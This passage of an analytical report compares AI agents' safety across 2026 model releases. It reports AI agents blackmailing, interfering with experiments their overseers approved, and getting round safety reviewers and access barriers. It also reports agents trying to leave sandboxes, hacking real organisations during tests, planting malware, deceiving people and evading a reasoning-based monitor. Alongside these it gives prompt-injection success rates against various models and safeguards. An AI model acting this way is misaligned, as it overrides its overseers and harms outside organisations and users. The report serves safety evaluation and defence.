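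Training on text other than conversations also helped. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. But that later training focused on harmlessness, so the result doesn't show whether the improvement would last through heavy training on ordinary agent work.

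Only one of the experiments tested whether adding tools to safety training helps. Kutasov and colleagues took harmful chat requests, left the user's words unchanged, and added descriptions of tools that were useless for the request. Models trained on a mixture that included these examples improved faster in the misbehaviour scenarios than models trained on the plain chats. The study's introduction says the additions reduced misbehaviour "substantially", but its results section calls the improvement "small but significant".

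The researchers also made the system prompts longer and more varied in the same examples, so the benefit may have come from the prompts instead of the tools. To find out which helped, Anthropic would need to train one copy of the model with only the new prompts and another with only the tools.

### Unfamiliar scenarios and ordinary misuse

Newer Claude models still take unauthorised actions in unfamiliar scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, placed agents in a fictional AI company that was about to run an experiment to which the agent had objected. They ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models and counted how often the agent blocked or changed the experiment without permission:

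| | Interfered openly | Interfered secretly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 11 |

The Claude models always told the team what they had done, which is much better than blackmail or secret sabotage, but they still overrode the people in charge in up to 13 of 20 runs. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates, partly because they developed the scenario by testing it on particular models, especially Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

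The tests also included harmful requests from a user. In one run, GPT-5.5 helped a fictional company founder mislead his investors about a payment to himself, and refused only when he asked it to falsify board minutes. In another run of the same scenario, it recognised the problem and refused to send the misleading notice. The model could evidently identify the fraud, but did not do so reliably while carrying out a series of office tasks.

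Training that stops a model from blackmailing people doesn't necessarily stop it from helping people misuse it. Haiku 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in Anthropic's test, but it refused only about two thirds of malicious coding requests and an even smaller share of harmful computer tasks. Safety training on agent tasks may have caused Haiku 5.5's improvement, but the two models differ in much more than their safety data, and Anthropic has not published an experiment that isolates the cause.

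Results from the larger models make it harder to argue that the new training methods raise refusal rates. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, but the Opus models' refusal rates for harmful computer tasks have gone both up and down since then. The methods may have kept those rates from falling further, but they have not produced a steady rise.

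## Have agents become harder to turn against their users?

Newer agents generally resist prompt injection better than older ones. In one benchmark, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5, released two months later. Google's models have also improved, while two successive OpenAI models scored about the same. But the benchmarks behind these results mostly reuse attacks that people developed against other models. A stronger automated attacker trained by Gray Swan AI succeeded in 91% of its attempts in a coding test of Opus 5.

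### Why refusing is not enough

An agent facing a prompt injection can't refuse the task, as it could with a request for malware, because the user's task is legitimate and refusing it would fail the user.

A planted instruction may not look harmful. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that marks an email about a contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. Marking the email as read would be fine if the user had asked for it. The agent needs to recognise who gave the instruction, and training it to refuse harmful requests doesn't necessarily teach this.

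A model can get better at resisting prompt injections without refusing more malicious requests. Opus 5 refused malicious coding requests about as often as Opus 4.8, but the success rate of prompt injections in Anthropic's coding test fell from 7.03% with Opus 4.8 to 0.56% with Opus 5.

### The public competition

Dziemian and colleagues report on a public competition run by Gray Swan, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. Some of the paper's co-authors are from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 41 scenarios covered coding, computer use and other work with tools. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. In total, 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5%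 against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These rates don't measure how often attacks succeed in real use. Participants could read the conversation before the attack and knew which action to aim for, and this made attacking easier. But the rates also leave out harmful actions that the user could have noticed. Counting those, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate.

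More capable models were not reliably safer. Across the 13 models, the correlation between scores on a difficult science exam and attack success was −0.31, which could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, both scored about 85% on the exam, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general ability.

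The researchers also reran 2,679 of the successful attacks, which worked 45% of the time on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older model, because some of the attacks were selected because they had already worked on it. But there were at most nine of these from each scenario, or 369 in all. Without them, the success rate would be at least about 36% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and at most 19% on Gemini 3 Pro, so the newer model was clearly more resistant to these attacks.

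### Success within 15 attempts

For the Opus 5 card, Anthropic used a newer Gray Swan benchmark built from the same kind of competition. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks, which the testers selected for working on several models. The attacks are meant to cause irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unwanted payments.

The main score is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p*, the score would be:

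Success within *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts would be about 38%, but the measured rate was 20.0%. The rate is probably lower because attacks succeed repeatedly in some scenarios and keep failing in others.

| | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
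|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

Anthropic proposed the original competition and published this comparison, in which its own models come first. But it tested Claude without extra safeguards, while the other companies' models may have had some. Any such difference would tend to make Claude's lead look smaller.

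The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is less certain than Claude's lead. If the score is an average over the 28 scenarios, Opus 4.8's 5.5% is about one and a half scenarios and Opus 5's 2.0% is about half of one, so a change in a single scenario could account for the difference. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is about five scenarios.

In September, Anthropic reported results from a larger version of the test, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with an attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts, compared with 6.5% for Fable 5. The rate for Opus 5 was 4.8%, more than twice its July figure, although the model was the same. The best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

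### The most capable model was not the most robust

Anthropic also reports separate tests for coding, computer use and browsing. The attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios and 14 computer scenarios, and ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios. These are the July success rates per attempt, with reasoning on and without added safeguards:

| | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
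|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 7.14% | 31.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.82% | 29.7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.54% | 3.70% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 2.25% | 0.93% |

Mythos 5 was the most capable of these models overall. At its release, Anthropic reported that the model had the best result so far on an external Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection. But in a browser, it was almost as easy to hijack as Opus 4.8 and about 30 times easier to hijack than Sonnet 5.

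Computer use shows the clearest improvement over several releases. In February, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that a single attack on Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time, rising to 78.6% within 200 attempts. The second figure corresponds to 11 of 14 scenarios, so this may have been the same test Anthropic used later. If so, attackers succeeded in 11 scenarios against Opus 4.6, seven against Opus 4.8 and one against Opus 5.

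In coding, much of the gain only made up for an earlier decline. None of the attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded in February's coding test, but 7.03% succeeded against Opus 4.8. The attackers may have improved in the meantime, but Opus 4.8 was an unusually weak baseline for measuring Opus 5's gain here, as it was for refusals of harmful computer tasks.

The browser result has a different weakness. Anthropic explains in its September card that the testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 may have done badly partly because it resembles Opus 4.7, and Sonnet 5 may have done well partly because nobody had tailored the attacks to it.

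### What added safeguards changed

A product's safeguards can stop a prompt injection that the model would have followed. Anthropic runs probes that inspect tool outputs and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. A stronger setting, auto mode, adds a filter that blocks dangerous tool calls.

In the browser test, auto mode reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 31.5% to 0.08%, or one attempt in 1,290. With these safeguards on, no attack succeeded against the other three models, and the large differences between the four models almost disappeared.

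No attack succeeded in 129 scenarios against Opus 5 with auto mode, though the older Opus 4.8 had come within one attempt of the same result. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports the zero as a breakthrough for the new model. The model's own improvement was from 31.5% to 3.70%, which is still large. With only 129 scenarios tested, the true failure rate could also be as high as about 2% of scenarios.

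Safeguards helped much less in computer use. Probes reduced the success rate against Opus 4.8 only from 7.14% to 5.11%.

A safeguard against harmful users can make an agent easier to hijack. In September, Gray Swan ran the coding test with Anthropic's misuse filters on, including the one that passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. With the same attacker and scenarios, the attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from 0.56% to 2.68%. Opus 4.8 had answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5. The rate for Sonnet 5, which passed on no requests, stayed at 0.3%.

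Fable 5.1 was affected even more, with attacks succeeding 9.26% of the time. Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1, and no attack succeeded on the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Those 369 may have been easier cases, since they hadn't triggered the filter. Anthropic says it is working on how its filters interact.

### Why fixed sets of attacks can mislead

Until this summer, Anthropic reported results from an older Gray Swan benchmark called Agent Red Teaming. It retired the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the test could no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) similarly reports that the company's latest models have saturated the robustness tests in common use.

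A near-perfect score on such a test shows that a model resists known attacks, which developers can train on, but real attackers can look for new ones. The score also depends on the choice of attacks, since a benchmark with mostly weak ones would make a strong model look almost invulnerable. In the public competition, the 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models, while none of the selected attacks that had beaten the open-weight Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5.

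Gray Swan's benchmark also favours models that were not in the competition, because no participant designed attacks against them. Anthropic now leaves the models that participants targeted out of its comparison. This is fairer, but every remaining score measures resistance to attacks designed for other models.

The stronger automated attacker shows how much this can matter. Gray Swan trained it for longer and with more varied attacks, then ran it on the same 40 coding scenarios:

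| | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 went from second best to worst, and even Sonnet 5 became about 65 times easier to hijack. The results for the other three models include answers from Opus 4.8, and every successful attack on Fable 5.1 was against one of those answers. Anthropic considers this a stress test because the attacker trained on the same scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. Real attackers rarely know their target so well, and repeated attempts may get them detected.

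Having people attack the newest model directly would provide better evidence than either automated attacker. Anthropic reported results from bug bounties of this kind in earlier system cards, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when the model came out.

### Other developers

Gray Swan has since launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a public comparison that it says it funds independently. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Google models resisted prompt injection best. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind.

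This, together with the improvement from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, suggests sustained progress at Google, although the tests differ and safeguards may have contributed. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes filters on incoming material, checks on the agent's actions and fixed limits on which links it can open. Google adds the limits because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

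Some recent open-weight models remain easy to hijack. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that, in the same tracker, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL and 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anyone who runs such a model on their own computers also has to supply the safeguards outside the model.

The security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider. Its paper *FrontierBreach* also describes the company's benchmark as the only one known to succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the 2.5% attack success rate in Gray Swan's tracker. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, so its claims need outside confirmation.

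OpenAI's models show little progress from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6. Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model, was within a point of GPT-5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic reports worse results for the other two GPT-5.6 models, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna. OpenAI trained GPT-Red to find such weaknesses automatically so that the company can fix them before wider release.

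## Does the gap reopen as agents become more capable?

The gap can reopen even while agents refuse harmful tasks more often, because a more capable agent does more harm with the tasks it still accepts. In Anthropic's Opus models, however, changes in refusal have mattered more than changes in skill.

Unrequested harmful actions have not risen or fallen steadily as models became more capable. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra overstepped its limits less often than the weaker GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute found the reverse in simulated cyberattacks. In 2026, models from both OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability.

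### More refusals and more harm

The harm an agent does on a set of harmful tasks depends on two rates:

Harm done = share of tasks accepted × share of accepted tasks completed

Suppose an older agent accepts many harmful tasks but usually fails at them, while a newer one accepts few and usually succeeds:

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful tasks accepted | 40% | 10% |
| Accepted tasks completed | 20% | 90% |
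| Harm done | 8% | 9% |
| Agentic harmlessness | 92% | 91% |

The newer agent refuses 90% of the tasks, compared with 60% for the older one, but does slightly more harm. If both models are harmless on 97% of chat requests, the gap between chat and agent use grows from 5 points to 6. A tester who counted only refusals would report that the gap had shrunk from 37 points to 7.

Harm falls only when acceptance falls by a larger factor than completion rises. Completion rose 4.5-fold here, so acceptance had to drop from 40% to below 8.9% (40% ÷ 4.5) for the newer agent to do less harm.

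This effect has a limit, because no agent can complete more than 100% of the tasks it accepts. In 2024, GPT-4o already scored about 90% on the AgentHarm tasks it accepted, so more skill could have raised its harm score by only about a ninth. The strongest models have little left to gain on tasks of that difficulty, but they can still gain a lot on tasks that older agents could not finish, such as a multi-stage cyberattack. A benchmark that keeps the same tasks for years won't measure those gains.

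Completion rates also depend on both skill and willingness. GPT-5.2, for example, apparently held back on AgentHarm tasks it had the skill to do. To measure skill alone, a developer needs a version of the model that doesn't hold back.

### Skill behind the refusals

Anthropic has such versions, which it calls "helpful-only" because they have had less harmlessness training. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports how well they ran a deceptive political campaign on simulated social media. Each campaign lasted several simulated weeks, during which the platforms banned accounts and limited posting. One scenario aimed to discourage a candidate's voters, and the other to inflame divisions between social groups. Each model ran each scenario eight times at three levels of difficulty. These are the median scores at the hardest level, out of 32:

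| Helpful-only version | Discouraging voters | Inflaming divisions |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 21.0 | 24.0 |
| Mythos 5 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Sonnet 5 | 18.5 | 22.0 |
| Opus 5 | 23.5 | 26.0 |

Opus 5 scored 2.5 points higher than Opus 4.8 in the first scenario and 2 points higher in the second. These gains are small given that each score is a median of only eight runs, and Anthropic judges that Opus 5 would still need substantial human direction to run a real campaign. If harm is proportional to the score, the gain in the first scenario raises the harm from each accepted task by 12%. A fall in the acceptance rate from 10% to 8.9% would offset that increase.

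The released models refused these tasks, so the extra skill did no harm in the test. But anyone who got past the refusals with a jailbreak could use it.

Hacking skill has also grown. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on short challenges. Astra's average success rate was 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, compared with 85% for Sol, and 100% in simulated network attacks, compared with 94% for Sol. The two models were about equal at evading detection. Astra's advantage was larger on harder problems. OpenAI found that Astra succeeded much more often than Sol on a set of 20 serious browser vulnerabilities disclosed this summer.

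Refusal rates have changed by larger factors than these scores on the campaigns and short challenges. Opus 5 accepted Anthropic's harmful computer tasks about a third as often as Opus 4.8 did. Greater skill in Opus 5 could have offset that drop only if Opus 4.8 had completed no more than about a third of the tasks it accepted. Opus 5.5 then accepted harmful tasks more often than Opus 5. If the tests are comparable, that rise would roughly triple the harm done even if Opus 5.5 were no more skilled than Opus 5. The computer-use gap in the Opus series therefore seems to have reopened because refusals weakened.

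OpenAI's models seem to be getting better at refusing harmful requests, but the gap between their safety in chat and in agent use is unknown. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of harmful requests to agents that grades the model's actions as well as its final reply. Astra behaved more safely than Sol in this test. It also did as well as or better than Sol on difficult chat requests, but OpenAI does not present the two tests as a matched pair.

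### Do refusals weaken over a long task?

A more capable agent can also work for longer, which gives it more chances to abandon a refusal. Claude models do worse in long conversations than on single requests, but this problem does not seem to be growing. In Anthropic's 120 long conversations about elections, Opus 5 scored 91% and Opus 4.8 scored 90%. OpenAI tested its models with an automated attacker that adapts to their answers over several turns, and found Astra more robust than earlier models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also describes Astra as harder to jailbreak than Sol over longer trajectories.

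For agents with tools, the best evidence comes from records of real incidents. Anthropic took the transcripts of three long hacking exercises in which its models had attacked real organisations. It placed several models at the point just before a harmful step and checked whether they would go ahead. The table gives approximate rates at which two newer models declined to proceed:

| Actions already in the transcript | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
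|---|---|---|
| 67 | 100% | 85% |
| 764 | Near 0% | 75% |
| 1,816 | 48% | 82% |

The situation in each transcript probably mattered more than its length, because neither model's rates fall from top to bottom as they should if length alone made a model less cautious. Mythos 5.1 stayed fairly steady throughout.

Models rarely stopped once an attack was well under way, though. In one incident, Anthropic's internal research model recognised after more than 1,200 actions that its target was a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran that moment many times, the same model stopped in only about 5.5% of reruns. Mythos 5.1 stopped in about 14%, Mythos 5 in under 1%, and the other six models never did.

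These reruns may exaggerate the problem, because most of the models were continuing a transcript that another model had written. They also concern attacks outside an exercise's intended limits, not harm that a user requested. A direct test would give an agent the same harmful request at the start of a task and again after hundreds of ordinary steps.

### Unrequested harmful actions from release to release

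In the model card for Opus 4.6, released in February, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took risky actions in coding and computer use without first asking the user. Its overall rate of misbehaviour was similar to that of Opus 4.5, but these actions had become more common in computer use. Anthropic did not consider the increase serious enough to affect the release.

After the summer's incidents, Anthropic tested eight models in simulation on two kinds of task that they could not complete without breaking the rules. One was a capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. The other required the agent to probe or break out of its sandbox.

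| | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Severely harmful actions included deceiving a person, planting malicious software and breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 was by far the worst model in this hacking exercise, and Anthropic presents its newest models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, as clear improvements on it. But they were no safer than Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February model, and probably somewhat less safe. If each model had 150 runs, Opus 5's rate of severely harmful actions was about two standard errors above Opus 4.6's, and Mythos 5.1's was 2.4 above.

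The results for attempts to leave the sandbox are better. Each Opus release tried less often than the one before, and Mythos 5.1 never tried, though Mythos 5 was an exception to this trend.

The absolute rates mean little, because Anthropic used an automated auditor that tries to provoke bad behaviour. Also, in the hacking exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only in runs where they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated.

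### OpenAI's models in two sets of tests

OpenAI compared Sol and Astra in several situations where an agent might overstep its limits. It ran most of these tests without the safeguards in its products.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's decision | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get round a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked a planted target outside its task | 55.4% | 0% |
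| Followed improper instructions on a message board | 52% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with instructions on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

Astra did better in every row. OpenAI built the first two tests after Astra had finished training, so it could not have trained the model on them. In the office tasks, telling Sol when to ask for approval more than halved its rate of harmful outcomes and reduced Astra's lead from 15.4 points to 5.

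OpenAI also simulated how Astra would behave on real coding tasks from its own staff. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that in 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for more serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. The difference is too large to be chance. In some of the flagged cases, Astra read private messages with a credential it had no clear permission to use, or bypassed a safeguard on a live system. Socket also reports that Astra received more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

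The fall in flags may overstate the improvement. OpenAI found these cases by having a judge read the model's written reasoning, and it also reports in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating thoughts. A model that behaved the same way but wrote less about it would receive fewer flags. This problem should affect the office tasks much less, because OpenAI measured outcomes in those tasks.

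AISI got a very different result when it tested for supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. In its simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models. A pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The targets were outside the assigned task, and AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which block help with hacking.

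The number of completed attacks depends on both willingness and skill, as does harm done in the formula above. If the two models attempted these attacks equally often, Astra would have needed to succeed 4.6 times as often per attempt to produce the whole difference. That seems like a lot, given that Sol already succeeded at most of Irregular's short challenges in finding vulnerabilities and attacking networks. But supply-chain attacks take more steps and may be much harder.

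OpenAI's test with a planted target does not contradict AISI's result. It covers only two services during unusually hard exercises, and OpenAI warns that a score of zero there does not mean Astra will respect every limit elsewhere. A model can learn to leave one kind of forbidden target alone and still attack another. To find out whether Astra did this, OpenAI and AISI could run both tests on the same version of Astra and count attempted as well as completed attacks.

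Astra's intended successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, also did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, and OpenAI shelved its planned October release, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Without a rate for both models on the same test, it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than Astra or OpenAI had raised its standards.

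### The incidents of 2026

All the incidents in this table began during tests of hacking ability.

| | Harm | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (January) | Broke into outside systems | Cyber safeguards off, internet open by mistake |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Cyber safeguards off, internet open by mistake |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Cyber safeguards off, internet open by mistake |
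| Anthropic's internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped | Cyber safeguards off, internet open by mistake |
| OpenAI agents (July) | Broke into Hugging Face | Agents meant to be isolated |
| OpenAI models, tested by Irregular | Broke into a real website | Internet open by mistake |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tested by AISI (July) | Tried to plant malicious code and deceive real people, with no lasting harm found | Cyber classifiers off, internet open on purpose |

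The four Anthropic incidents involved seven runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. One outside company built all the exercises. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

In July, Anthropic described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. After learning more, it concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning and recklessness.

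The evidence against Mythos 5 is the strongest. When Anthropic edited that model's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm more often but still went ahead. It stopped only when the evidence that the internet was real was unambiguous.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company with the same name as the fictional one in the exercise, but assumed it had permission to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried and failed eight times to abandon its task, which suggests that some harnesses need a better way for an agent to stop.

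The safeguards that were off would probably have helped. Anthropic found that the cyber classifiers in Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that Claude Code's auto mode would have caught two of them. But a monitor that relied on the model's written reasoning missed the Mythos 5 attack, because that reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

The Hugging Face attack involved far more agents. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they should have been isolated from one another. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

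The case Irregular found resembles the Opus 4.7 incident. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the website OpenAI's models broke into had the same name as the fictional company in their exercise.

AISI's tests are the most useful for comparing models, because several models faced similar conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models, all with internet access:

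| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the attempts, though it describes some as narrow escapes that depended on people's vigilance.

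Mythos 5 acted outside its limits in 21% of its runs and Sol in 3%. Some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent and the real difference is uncertain.

The instructions left some room for misunderstanding. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several that were off limits, but did not explain what the agents could do on the open internet. In some runs, an error also made the challenge seem impossible to solve within the rules. The error can't fully explain the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

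### Capability, longer runs, wider access or more use?

Greater capability made these incidents possible, since a model must be able to break into a computer before it can do so without permission. Testers also give stronger models harder exercises. But capability does not determine how a model behaves when it meets an obstacle. Mythos 5.1 is more capable than Mythos 5 and took severely harmful actions less than half as often in Anthropic's simulated exercise. Opus 5 is more capable than Opus 4.8 and did better on Anthropic's automated audit. Astra was also harder to hijack than Sol. In a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against Sol.

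An experiment with Opus 4.8 shows how much training matters. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack that required little hacking skill, and none of its eight released models attacked. A version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that reward cheating attacked in 38% of runs, while the released version, with much the same abilities, never did. Anthropic also found that more alignment training made biased reasoning less common, though it could not identify a single cause for Mythos 5's behaviour.

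Longer runs probably contribute too, simply because they contain more decisions. In its monitoring of internal use, Anthropic found that Opus 5 tried to get round restrictions, or gain access it shouldn't have, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is one response from the model, and a long task can contain thousands. If the chance were exactly 0.01% at each step and the steps were independent, the share of tasks with at least one attempt would be:

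20 steps: 1 − 0.9999^20 ≈ 0.2%

1,800 steps: 1 − 0.9999^1,800 ≈ 16%

The true share is probably lower, since 0.01% is an upper limit and attempts likely cluster in a few tasks. Still, a rate that seems negligible for a single response can matter over a day's work.

Long runs are also hard to test before release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before wider internal use of its agents. Mythos Preview's most concerning behaviour appeared only after that review, in monitored use. The longest run in Anthropic's later incidents lasted about 34 hours, too long to fit within such a review.

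Internet access explains why the harm reached real organisations. The software developer Simon Willison calls AISI's incident "entirely unsurprising", given that the agents had open internet access and no cyber classifiers. Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But access can't explain why some models behaved worse than others. All seven models in AISI's runs could reach the internet, and Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs with unsanctioned actions. It also behaved worst in Anthropic's hacking simulation, where it had no real access.

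More use produces more incidents even if the rate stays the same. The number of known incidents also rose during 2026 partly because developers had started looking for them, and more thorough searches find more. Anthropic found its first three incidents in a scan of about 141,000 transcripts. It later found the January incident in transcripts that scan had missed, then searched about 481 million transcripts, chosen more widely, without finding another of similar severity.

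Growth in use can also outweigh a real improvement in the model. At the rates in OpenAI's simulation, Astra would cause more serious incidents in total than Sol if people gave it more than about 2.1 times as many tasks.
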